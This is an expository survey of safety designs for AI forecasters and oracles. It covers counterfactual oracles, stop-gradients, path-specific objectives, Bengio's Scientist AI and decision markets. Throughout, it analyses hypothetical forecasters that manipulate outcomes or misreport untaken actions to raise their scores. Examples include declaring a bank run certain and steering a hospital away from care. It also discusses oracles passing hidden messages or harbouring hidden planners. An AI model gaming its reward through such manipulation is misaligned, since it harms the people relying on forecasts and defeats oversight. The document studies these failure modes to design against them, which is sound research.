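A system that can only name a company cannot write a persuasive plea for its own release. Such a system can also help with questions whose answers people can judge only after acting on them. For example, a funder choosing between research projects could support the project the system names and another chosen at random, then reward the system according to how much better its choice did.

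A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, though. Suppose the bank forecaster can answer only "yes" or "no", which the designer scores as forecasts of 100% and 0%. "Yes" has an expected score of 0.892 and "no" has 0.838, so the forecaster still predicts the run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not the system gives an answer. The bank question fails this test. If the system gives no answer, the chance of a run is 10% and "no" is the better answer, but once people read the answers, "yes" scores higher. To apply the test, an overseer has to know something about how people will react, and an overseer who doesn't know f may not.

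Short lists also limit how much information the system can convey. If the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, the list can have at most 32 entries. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, and splitting the answer between two systems may let each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if someone can check and reward the first half before the second system starts.

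### When the hidden answer gets out

People whose answer was withheld may ask again. Suppose they do so in the bank example and the forecaster gives the same answer. At a hiding rate of 1%, people will read the second answer 99% of the time. Announcing that a run is certain therefore makes a run about 94% likely even when the device hid the first announcement. That announcement now has an expected score of 0.875, against 0.82 for an honest forecast of 10%, so most of the incentive to manipulate returns.

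Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question after the device has hidden the first answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein doubt that this rule would be obeyed, because people want all their questions answered and can rephrase them or break them into parts. Answers to different questions can also be logically connected. For example, a published forecast of the bank's share price may reveal much of a hidden forecast of a run.

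A commenter on *oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the two designs, suggested that the forecaster assume all its future answers will be hidden too. Armstrong replied that this would base every forecast on a very unlikely and peculiar world. If the device hid 1% of answers, it would hide five in a row only once in ten billion attempts, and by then the person asking would be behaving rather oddly out of frustration. He preferred to reduce repeated questions.

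### Forecasters that read one another

Someone else's public forecast can also undermine a hidden one. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its own forecast, given that people will see the other's.

If the second system publishes p₂, the first does best to report f(p₂), and the second does best to report f(p₁) if the first publishes p₁. Both can be right if they give the same self-consistent forecast. Suppose two such systems forecast the bank run and take turns adjusting to each other's latest figure. Starting from 50%, the forecast falls to 12% after ten adjustments and is approaching 10%. Starting from 70%, it rises to 88% after ten adjustments and is approaching 90%.

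This is less bad than the original problem, because neither system gains by making the outcome more predictable and the forecasts end up accurate. But the bank's survival now depends on where the exchange started, which is no better than having it depend on a forecaster's score.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post blamed this kind of failure on using separate random devices. If each device independently hides its forecast 1% of the time, both forecasts are hidden only once in 10,000 questions. A shared device could hide both once in 100. Rival companies would have to agree to share one, and all their customers would lose their forecasts at the same time.

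Forecasts made at different times can interact too. In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask either type of oracle. Some entrants proposed predicting text, such as the best AI safety posts of the coming months or a message from the users to their past selves. Others pointed out that if a hostile AI gained control of the text during the hidden period, an accurate forecast would reproduce whatever it had written. A series of overlapping forecasts could pass such a message back from much further in the future. Participants proposed pausing the use of these oracles for N days whenever the device hides an N-day forecast, and insuring customers against the interruption. This would stop messages from passing between forecasts, but a single forecast could still carry a message from within its own N days.

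### Imagining a world without the forecaster

A designer could instead ask the forecaster to predict what would happen if it didn't exist. Hudson and Treutlein show how this can lead back to self-consistent forecasts. People with an important question and no forecaster have a good reason to build one, so the original forecaster predicts that they will build a replacement and has to predict what it would tell them. The replacement, asked the same question about its own absence, predicts another replacement. If the forecasts along this chain converge, they converge to a self-consistent forecast.

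The chain breaks if we imagine a world where nobody can build a forecaster. But that world is very different from ours, and we can't use a random device to produce training outcomes from it. One commenter suggested a smaller change, a world where forecasters exist but, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read their forecasts, so nobody would bother to build a second one. This world is closer to ours, but it would be just as hard to observe.

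Hudson and Treutlein also suggest imagining a simple stand-in that gives fixed probabilities. If the stand-in always gives a 30% chance of a bank run, the forecaster reports 24.6%, the chance after people have read the stand-in's figure. There is no further round of replacements. But the forecast depends on the stand-in: one that always gives 70% would lead to a forecast of about 72%. Hudson and Treutlein warn that the forecaster must have no control over which stand-in is used.

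### Making later questions easier

A forecaster that tries to maximise its total score over many questions can also gain from forecasts that people read. Those forecasts earn no score themselves, but they may change which questions people ask next.

Suppose the forecaster distorts a report by 20 percentage points. If the device hides the report, the distortion lowers its expected score under the quadratic rule by 0.08. If people read the report, suppose the distortion leads them to ask next about an event with a 90% chance instead of one with a 50% chance. This raises the expected score for an honest answer from 0.50 to 0.82, but that answer is scored only if it is hidden too. At a hiding rate of 1%, the distortion has an expected loss of 0.0008 and an expected gain of about 0.0032. Lowering the hiding rate doesn't help, because it shrinks both by about the same factor.

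Armstrong and O'Rourke's design assumes that the system won't plan beyond the current question, since the reward covers only that question and the session ends before anyone reads the answer. A commenter on *oracle paper* asked why a system should be incapable of long-term planning. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the system's reward, so in theory they can make it care about only one question. Trazzi worried that a system might still want its near-identical successors to do well. Others replied that a system has no reason to care about its successors if it considers only how its own answer causally affects the current reward.

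Training on one question at a time may not be enough to produce such a system. A commenter on Wei Dai's post described a learning algorithm that keeps the system unchanged after a success and scrambles its parameters after a failure. Although the algorithm looks only at the current question, over a long run it favours systems whose answers help them succeed on later questions, because those systems are scrambled less often. The commenter later decided that this argument doesn't seem to apply to common learning algorithms. Hudson and Treutlein think many training methods may well produce forecasters that treat each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee or test for this. They would prefer a forecaster that ignores all the effects of its forecasts, a property they call consequence-blindness (discussed in the next section).

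### Forecasts for people who were never warned

Even if all these safeguards work, the forecast describes a world in which nobody saw it. Sometimes that is what people want to know. In the earlier sandbag example, a counterfactual oracle reports a 90% chance of a flood, and publishing that figure leads residents to pile up enough sandbags to cut the chance to 54%. Residents deciding whether the sandbags are worth the trouble need the 90% figure, because it is the chance of a flood if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about risk warnings in general, which people hope will be "self-negating".

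The same figure misleads anyone who wants to know how likely the flood is now. A family that is deciding whether to leave, and knows the neighbours are already filling sandbags, needs the 54%. A regulator can use the answer to "would this bank fail if we said nothing?", but a depositor who has just read that answer in the newspaper needs to know how likely the bank is to fail now that it has been published. In the election example, the oracle's published forecast would be wrong by 26 points, the same error as under Chan's heavy audit penalty.

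The oracle learns what happens when people expect a forecast and don't get one. As with the missing flood bulletin discussed earlier, that may differ from what would happen in a town that never had forecasts, so its forecasts may not address the question that was asked.

Armstrong suggests comparing the hidden-world forecast with one that accounts for publication, to see how much influence the forecast could have. For the company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction, the second forecast would be 10.5. The comparison could be a useful warning, but the second forecast has to come from a forecaster that considers its own influence, and hiding forecasts was meant to avoid relying on such a forecaster.

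Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers cases where outcomes depend on what the person asking comes to believe, and rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The person asking expects to read it, so a forecast that assumes otherwise "describes the wrong world". But asking what will happen after publication again requires a choice between several self-consistent forecasts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, leave that choice to separate software with explicit, audited criteria.

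Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead, using a rule fixed in advance. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach. If the bank had a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, and the self-consistent forecast were 10%, the oracle would report 10% to 30%. Depositors would get a vaguer answer, but the oracle would have no choice about what to report.

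## Training a forecaster without credit for its influence

Hiding forecasts deprives some readers of them, and the forecasts that are published predict what would happen if nobody saw them. A designer can instead publish every forecast and train the forecaster so that it gets no credit for how publication affects the outcome. The reward then neither penalises influence nor encourages it. Widely read forecasts will still change what happens, but the designer hopes the forecaster won't have learned to choose forecasts for that purpose.

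### Holding the outcome fixed

Most machine-learning systems learn by gradient methods, which adjust the system a little at a time in whichever direction raises its score. For a published forecast p, the slope of the expected score is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p),

where g(p) is again the forecaster's stake in the event and g′(p) is the curvature that makes inaccuracy costly. The first term pushes the forecast towards the truth. The second pushes the truth in whichever direction pays the forecaster more.

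A stop-gradient makes the training software treat a quantity as a constant when it calculates the slope. If the designer applies one to f(p), the second term disappears. The remaining slope, g′(p)(f(p) − p), is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so between 0% and 100% the forecast can settle only where f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same result for any number of outcomes. Under the quadratic rule, the full slope at the honest 90% forecast of a bank run is 1.02, which pushes the forecaster towards 100%, but with the stop-gradient the slope there is zero.

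The designer doesn't need to know f to do this. Suppose the newspaper in the bank example publishes 70%, which makes the chance of a run 71.8%, and then adjusts its forecaster slightly (with a step size of 0.01) after seeing the outcome. The forecast rises by 1.2 points if there is a run and falls by 2.8 points if there isn't, so on average it rises by 0.07 points, towards the true chance. Each adjustment depends only on which forecast would have scored better with the outcome held fixed.

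### Retraining on the results

Repeated retraining does the same thing in larger steps. The designer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, fits a new forecaster to those results and publishes again. With enough data, each round replaces p with f(p). The process can settle only on a forecast that is still the best one for the outcomes it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this property performative stability, which is equivalent to self-consistency under a strictly proper rule.

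In the bank example, a small difference in the first forecast leads to opposite results.

| Rounds of retraining | First forecast 59% | First forecast 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 67% |
| 20 | 13% | 86% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |

Publishing a forecast between 10% and 60% makes the real chance of a run slightly lower than the forecast, so the forecast falls each round. Between 60% and 90%, the real chance is slightly higher than the forecast, so the forecast rises. A forecast of exactly 60% would not change, but the influence slope there is 1.225, so each round increases any small deviation by about a fifth. The slopes at 10% and 90% are 0.4 and 0.64, so small deviations from those forecasts shrink each round. Training with small gradient steps takes longer, but the dividing line is still 60%.

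Nobody chose the outcome in either column, and the forecaster gained nothing from a run on the bank. Yet a difference of two percentage points in the first forecast determined whether the bank would probably survive or probably fail. That difference might have come from an unusually bad year in the historical data, or from the random numbers used to set up the system before training.

Oesterheld and colleagues think such a forecaster could be safer than one that maximises its score, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't select among self-consistent forecasts to serve any goal. This is an advantage if the worry is a powerful system pursuing its own ends, but it does little to help the depositors. A designer who knew about the dividing line could start the process at 10%, but would then be deliberately choosing the outcome, using knowledge of f that overseers may not have.

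Retraining may also never settle. In the earlier example, an authority steps in whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, which lowers the real chance from 80% to 25%. Full retraining would make the forecast alternate between 80% and 25% forever, wrong by 55 points every time. Small gradient steps would keep the forecast hovering around 50%, which is also wrong.

### How the credit comes back

A stop-gradient blocks only one way a forecaster can be rewarded for its influence, and reinforcement learning opens another. Reinforcement learning scores each trial forecast on an outcome that the forecast itself has influenced, so a bank-run forecaster would earn 0.820 on average for publishing 90% and 0.840 for publishing 92%. Training would keep raising the forecast until it gave a 100% chance of a run, even from a starting forecast of 59%, from which retraining leads down to 10%.

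Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training settings can also favour influential forecasters. This happens if the designer trains many forecasters, each with a stop-gradient, and keeps the settings that produced the highest total score. A company could make this mistake by comparing live track records. The forecaster that says a run is certain outscores the honest one that says 10% by an average of 0.072, so the company would keep the manipulative forecaster.

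The benchmark matters similarly when designers measure regret, the gap between a forecaster's total score and what a better-informed rival would have scored. Oesterheld and colleagues score the rival on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own reports. They show that average regret then goes to zero if and only if average prediction error does, so the honest 10% forecaster has no average regret. Other researchers score the rival on the outcomes that the rival's reports would have caused. The honest forecaster then falls short by 0.072 on every question, because the rival could have announced that a run was certain.

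### One question at a time

A forecaster that adds up its scores over many questions can also gain by making later questions easier. Once a bank has failed, forecasting whether it will suffer another run is trivial, and the forecaster scores 1 each month instead of the 0.82 it gets for an honest 10% forecast about an open bank. An early failure therefore raises its score by up to 0.18 in every later month, on top of the 0.072 it gains on the first question by announcing certainty.

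A myopic objective counts only the score on the current question. This removes the gain in later months but leaves the 0.072, so the objective needs to be combined with a stop-gradient or something similar. Hudson and Treutlein think myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous it is for a forecaster to choose among self-consistent forecasts.

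They also mention a hybrid forecaster, which they consider unlikely. It treats questions separately unless two forecasts are equally good, in which case it picks the one that helps with later questions. In the bank example, the honest 10% and 90% forecasts tie, so this forecaster would pick 90% because later questions about a failed bank are very easy to forecast.

### Cutting a path in a causal diagram

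A causal diagram of the bank example has four arrows. Three form a chain from the forecast to the depositors' behaviour, then to the outcome, then to the score. The fourth goes directly from the forecast to the score, because the scoring rule compares the forecast with the outcome. The forecaster can therefore raise its score either by being accurate or by influencing the depositors.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents on the effect that travels along permitted routes only. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. The designer therefore removes the arrows into the delicate part when calculating the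 reward. The agent's reward for an action a becomes

U(a, Z₀),

where Z₀ is the state that the delicate part would have reached under some default action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links this to intention. Under its formal definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss bank runs, but their method applies directly to them. If the designer treats the depositors' behaviour as delicate and makes silence the default, the chance of a run used in scoring is 10% whatever the forecaster publishes. This creates the same incentives as hiding forecasts, but the designer calculates what would happen if nobody saw the forecast instead of observing it. If the default is the previous forecast, the best report is whatever chance of a run that forecast produced, which amounts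 to one round of retraining.

This differs from a penalty on impact because the agent loses nothing when the delicate part changes. In the earlier flood example, the penalty on evacuations lowered the best report from the true 90% to 70%. If the training objective instead leaves out the forecast's effect through evacuations, the best report is 90%, however many people leave.

A small experiment by Farquhar and colleagues compares a standard agent with one that has a path-specific objective, for which a person's position is delicate. Each agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but the person is blocking the short route. The standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route, while the path-specific agent takes the long one. When the experimenters made 10% of the path-specific agent's moves random, it sometimes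 knocked the person in by accident and then took the short route, so it still responded to changes in the world that it hadn't deliberately caused.

They also simulated recommender systems whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing systems replaced the worst, which rewarded systems for making users more predictable. Path-specific scoring slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were completely random.

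Removing the incentive is therefore enough only where unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, which is a property of the environment and is unrelated to performative stability. A bank close to its tipping point doesn't meet the condition, because a retrained forecaster that starts at 61% causes a run even though it has no incentive to.

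The method also requires a lot of knowledge, because someone has to draw the diagram, decide which parts are delicate and estimate how those parts would have behaved under the default action. Experiments alone can't establish these effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. For a bank forecast, the designer again has to predict what would happen without the forecast.

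### Forecasters that ignore their own effects

Stop-gradients and path-specific objectives control what training rewards, but users depend on how the finished forecaster chooses its forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein call a forecaster consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its forecast and the world it is forecasting. Such a forecaster treats the rest of the world as fixed, so there is one right answer and nothing to gain from manipulation. They consider this ideal for safety because otherwise someone has to make the forecaster pick the self-consistent forecast that is best for humanity. People hoped to avoid that kind of value judgement by building an oracle.

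A consequence-blind forecaster disregards both what its report would cause and what its report implies about other forecasters' reports. Suppose two newspapers use identical copies of one forecaster. Neither copy's report causes the other's, but each is excellent evidence of what the other will be. A forecaster that reasons from this evidence might announce a bank run because the other copy will then have announced one too, which makes a run more predictable.

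A forecaster asked about a hypothetical world could still choose its answer to influence the real one. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of someone who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, and who may pick an answer to impress their friends. In the same way, a counterfactual oracle might describe a world without forecasts but choose its words for their effect on this one. According to Hudson and Treutlein, such an oracle is safe only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

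Training on historical data may not distinguish a forecaster that ignores the consequences of its forecasts from one that plans to exploit its influence. The data contain no cases in which the new system's forecasts affected the outcome, because the system didn't exist yet. Both kinds of forecaster can therefore fit the data equally well, and differ only after people start reading their forecasts.

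One way to get consequence-blindness would be to make the system unaware that it exists. Designers would have to find and delete that knowledge inside the model or remove every clue to it from the training data, possibly including the fact that machines can make predictions. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody yet knows how to make it more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly warn that a system trained with stop-gradients may have the right incentives in training but still pursue a different objective on new questions.

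### Scientist AI

LawZero, the nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the most developed plan for training a forecaster that gains nothing from the effects of its forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that current models learn to care about the consequences of their outputs because developers train them to please people. LawZero's alternative centres on a Predictor that only estimates how probable statements are. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the change as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

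*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out the formal case. The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is calculated by starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and giving more weight to those that better explain a fixed body of data. Once the starting weights and the data are fixed, every question has one correct answer, which leaves no room for preferences about what happens next.

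To prepare the data, software labels each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something that someone said. For example, the system learns from a Flat Earth Society page that the society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, not that the statement is true. Whenever a record reports a claim, a second component, the Explainer, has to consider the claim's truth as a possible part of the explanation. Users can then ask whether the claim is true rather than what people would say. The system treats threats, sales pitches and pleas in the data as behaviour to explain rather than examples to imitate.

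The second requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that no part of the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between versions by their accuracy after release. The company with two bank forecasters kept the manipulator because it chose by accuracy after release. Later outcomes can be included in the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

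One suggested way to build this uses a stop-gradient between two parts of the objective:

J = J_past(beliefs about the past) + J_future(forecasts, with beliefs about the past held fixed).

The system learns how the world works from the first part and applies that knowledge in the second. Errors in its forecasts of the future therefore can't change its beliefs about how the world works. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this construction meets their formal definition.

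That definition uses symmetry. In a simple example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing any probability between 25% and 75% for a step right makes it the true probability. A forecaster could steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting 75% when it is left of 5 and 25% when it is right of 5. These forecasts would all be accurate, so accuracy alone can't prevent the steering. Consequence-invariance requires the forecasts to be mirror images around zero. A pull towards 5 would need an equal pull towards −5, which makes it impossible to steer to 5 from every starting position.

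The forecaster could still steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection is only as strong as the available symmetries. Past data already show that a bank run and a quiet month have different causes and effects, so they are not mirror images, and the formal condition may offer little protection there.

### What the Predictor may know

Unlike a consequence-blind forecaster, the Predictor may have an accurate model of its influence. It learns to treat publication as an action and to predict the effects, but it isn't rewarded for producing them. In the bank example, it could report how likely a run would be after each possible forecast.

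Separate software, called the scaffold, selects what to publish. It chooses between self-consistent forecasts by explicit, audited rules, and if none exists, it can publish the forecast that comes closest to being self-consistent. A guardrail also withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's estimate, would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if nothing were published. If the chance of a run is 10% with nothing published, publishing 10% leaves the odds unchanged, but publishing 90% multiplies them by 81, so almost any threshold would block the 90% forecast.

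The guardrail measures a forecast's effect against what would have happened if no forecast had been given. Like an influence penalty, it therefore needs a definition of harm and an estimate of that alternative outcome. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that theirs can be imperfect because training doesn't reward the Predictor for finding its gaps. This is a considerable advantage over a penalty in the reward, which gives the forecaster an incentive to find ways around it. But even a forecaster with no incentive to cause harm can wrongly estimate what would have happened without its forecast.

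### The accuracy argument

The guardrail uses the Predictor's estimates of harm, so the design depends on the Predictor being accurate. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computing power, its answers will approach the Bayesian posterior and confident mistakes will become rare. Their definition of a confident mistake has adjustable thresholds. For example, it can count cases where the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%.

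They prove that such mistakes become rare, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask. The wider argument also assumes that at least one explanation the system can consider is correct, that the data keep revealing more about the world, and that a statement written as a fact keeps its intended meaning in fields where nearly all the data are things people said. They suggest tests for the last assumption, such as checking whether the Predictor answers paraphrases, translations and contradictions consistently.

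Even a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could give a false answer. If the data contain few bank runs, the posterior may be badly wrong about how depositors will react, and the Predictor will reproduce the error.

### The safety theorem

The safety argument asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident before it reaches the posterior. Dangerous means that, even behind the guardrail, publishing its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. At every stage of training,

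chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised Predictors can be sorted into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands, which is the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous, is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a million.

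The difficult part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical moments for each user. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. They argue that C is small because no training signal points towards harmful consequences, so any concentration on dangerous Predictors would have to come from accidental correlations.

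| Assumption | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Some harms need few mistakes |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | Danger may correlate with something training favours |
| Training can't reach Predictors that random initialisation could never produce | Mainly a technical condition |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Many acceptable answers may add up to serious harm |
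| Nobody chose the prior or the data to steer events | Someone could tamper with either |
| Staying silent is safe | A missing flood warning can cost lives |

The theorem requires only the third assumption and a finite C. The other assumptions determine whether the bound is small and whether it describes a safe system. Consequence-invariance is the main reason for believing the second assumption, but it isn't a formal premise of the theorem.

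This argument doesn't fit the bank run well, because one badly wrong estimate on one day could let an announcement that a run is certain past the guardrail. With the same illustrative 1% chance of a mistake, the share of dangerous Predictors would be 1% rather than one in 10^20,000. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from the argument. The design therefore relies on accuracy to prevent the kind of harm a single forecast can do, and the theorem adds little. The theorem is much more relevant to a system that might deceive its overseers over thousands of answers.

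### Objections and replies

A sceptic might reply that training regularly finds networks that random initialisation would almost never produce, so being rare at initialisation is weak evidence of being rare after training. Comparing Predictors with the same loss partly answers this, because the argument then holds even if training finds rare accurate networks, as long as it doesn't favour the dangerous ones among them. But nobody can calculate C or R. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim. The low-loss bands that matter most would also be very hard to sample, because random networks almost never predict well.

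Another objection is that the Predictor might contain a hidden planner with aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a planner would have to appear in the Explainer's stated reasons or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the loss penalises and the theorem treats as rare. They accept that beliefs the system can't put into words might escape this check. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the guarantees are enough for safety even though the system may withhold some of what it knows.

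The best reason to distinguish predicting from acting, even when people follow the predictions, is that an agent adapts its outputs to get the outcome it wants. Some people doubt the distinction because a forecaster seems to be governing if a government does whatever its answers imply. But if depositors began doing the opposite of what forecasts suggested, an agent that wanted a bank run would switch to reassuring them. A disinterested forecaster would have no such aim, although its answers could still do great damage.

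Another objection is practical: leading AI systems are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that this design may arrive too late. The full design can't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments could still fine-tune one on labelled data to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. Their paper contains no experiments and leaves this testing to future work. They also propose training the Predictor on toy situations in which a forecast changes its own outcome, so that it can learn the effects of publishing a forecast.

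## Asking for a forecast of each possible action and making forecasters compete

A forecast usually changes the world because somebody acts on it. A designer can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of a bad outcome under each action people might take in response, rather than one overall probability. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, these probabilities stay the same whatever the forecaster publishes.

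The forecaster can still influence which action people take. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains when people choose the action with the most predictable result, and it can lie about the alternatives to make them choose it. Researchers have found several solutions since 2010, including one in which two or more forecasters compete.

### One probability for each response

In the earlier example of an authority that intervenes whenever the forecast chance of a bad outcome exceeds 50%, no single forecast is accurate. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving the chance for each action, 80% without intervention and 25% with it. Both figures remain correct whatever the authority does after reading them. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for several emission scenarios.

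Boeken and colleagues worked out when exactly one accurate conditional forecast is sure to exist. Every causal route from the forecast to the outcome must pass through the action, and the action and the outcome must not share a hidden cause. The forecaster then can't choose between several self-consistent forecasts. If some route bypasses the action, a causal diagram alone can't guarantee that any accurate forecast exists.

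Both conditions can fail in a bank run. Suppose a newspaper publishes forecasts of the chance of a run with and without a central bank guarantee of deposits. Depositors who read that a run is 90% likely without a guarantee may withdraw their money before the central bank has decided anything. Showing the forecasts only to the central bank would prevent this. But the central bank may also have private information. If it guarantees deposits after a reassuring forecast, it probably knows something bad about the bank, so a run is more likely than if it had done so after an alarming forecast.

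### A lie that nobody can test

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, showed how a forecaster can exploit the choice of action. In their example, action 1 leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and action 2 only 25%. The decision maker takes whichever action has the better forecast, and the forecaster earns the logarithmic score for its forecast of that action.

If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes action 1, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. Suppose the forecaster instead gives action 1 a 20% chance of success and honestly gives action 2 25%. The decision maker now takes action 2, and the expected score is

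0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The forecaster gains 0.131, and the chance of a good outcome falls by half. The forecast for action 2 is perfectly accurate. The forecast for action 1 is false, but nobody takes action 1, so there is no outcome to check it against.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a hospital example with higher stakes. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster who gives a single figure scores best by reporting exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the patient doesn't get extra care. Conditional forecasts don't help if only one forecaster makes them. Under the quadratic rule, an honest pair of forecasts leads to extra care and an expected score of 0.68. The forecaster can get 0.82 by giving the true 90% risk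 without extra care and claiming that extra care would raise it further.

Othman and Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best. They proved that under any symmetric scoring rule, the forecaster sometimes gains by steering the decision maker away from the best action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to specify which ones are good.

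An asymmetric rule can make the forecaster want the decision maker to take the better action. With G(q) = q², from the first section, an honest forecaster in Othman and Sandholm's example has an expected score of 0.25 if the decision maker takes action 1, the better one, and 0.0625 if they take action 2. But this works only because the designer has built into the rule which outcome is good, and doing that for many possible outcomes again requires a list of values.

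In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster is honest about the action that the decision maker takes. Boeken and colleagues showed that under other decision rules, the forecaster can gain by misreporting that action too. Suppose the true chances are the same, but the decision maker takes action 2 only if its forecast is at least 40% and the forecast for action 1 is at most 40%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, honest forecasts lead to action 1 and an expected score of 0.50. Reporting 40% for both actions leads to action 2 and an expected score of 0.58, although both forecasts are wrong.

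They proved that this problem is general. Under the usual scoring rules, a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable outcome can outscore a perfect forecast of an unpredictable one. Whenever a rule allows this, some way of choosing actions rewards inaccurate forecasts. To rule this out, a designer must restrict how the decision maker chooses, or base the score on more than one forecast and one outcome.

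### Taking every action some of the time

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues found a solution that uses random choice. They studied decision markets, in which experts take turns revising a set of conditional forecasts. Each expert earns the score of their forecast minus the score of the previous one, so they profit by improving the forecast for whichever action the decision maker takes.

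In one example, a project manager must hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the market's forecast for B was already right. If the expert lowers the figure for B to 69%, the manager hires A, and the quadratic rule pays the expert 0.02 on average for improving the forecast for A.

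To prevent this, the manager gives every developer some chance of being hired and divides the expert's score by that chance. If d is the probability of taking an action and s is the usual score for its forecast, that action contributes

d × (s/d) = s

to the expected payment. The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them. Honesty still earns 0.02 on average, but lowering B to 69% now has an expected cost of 0.024, because the manager might hire B anyway.

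Random choice without this adjustment isn't enough. Suppose Boeken and colleagues' decision maker chooses each action with equal probability one time in three and otherwise follows the 40% rule. The false pair of forecasts still scores about 0.56 on average, compared with 0.52 for the honest pair.

Chen and colleagues also proved that full honesty requires every action to have some chance of being chosen. If the manager will certainly not hire B, two experts who disagree only about B face the same expected payment for every report, so no payment rule can make both of them strictly prefer to report truthfully.

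The cost depends on how rarely the manager is willing to take the worse actions. The score for an action taken 1% of the time is multiplied by 100, and the largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A manager with a limited budget must therefore give every action some minimum probability. If the largest payment before scaling is $1 and the manager can afford $50, every developer needs at least a 2% chance of being chosen. With ten developers, the best one can have at most an 82% chance.

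Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to hire a slower developer at random is "simply not credible". In the hospital example, keeping the promise would mean withholding life-saving care from some patients. The decision maker also needs to know the exact probability of each action, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether estimated probabilities can preserve the right incentives. Training a machine forecaster this way takes a lot of data if some actions are very rare.

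Simulations are a more natural setting because a bad action there harms nobody. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated a decision market whose participants each held part of the relevant information. The participants learned from scores of this kind which action suited which circumstances.

Choosing actions at random also helps with the repeated-outcome penalty described earlier. Boeken and colleagues apply the penalty separately for each action, comparing the forecast for that action with how often the event happened when the action was taken. The evaluator has to observe at least two outcomes for every action that people take, but doesn't need to know the probability of taking it. If every action has some chance of being taken, only a fully accurate set of forecasts minimises the average penalty.

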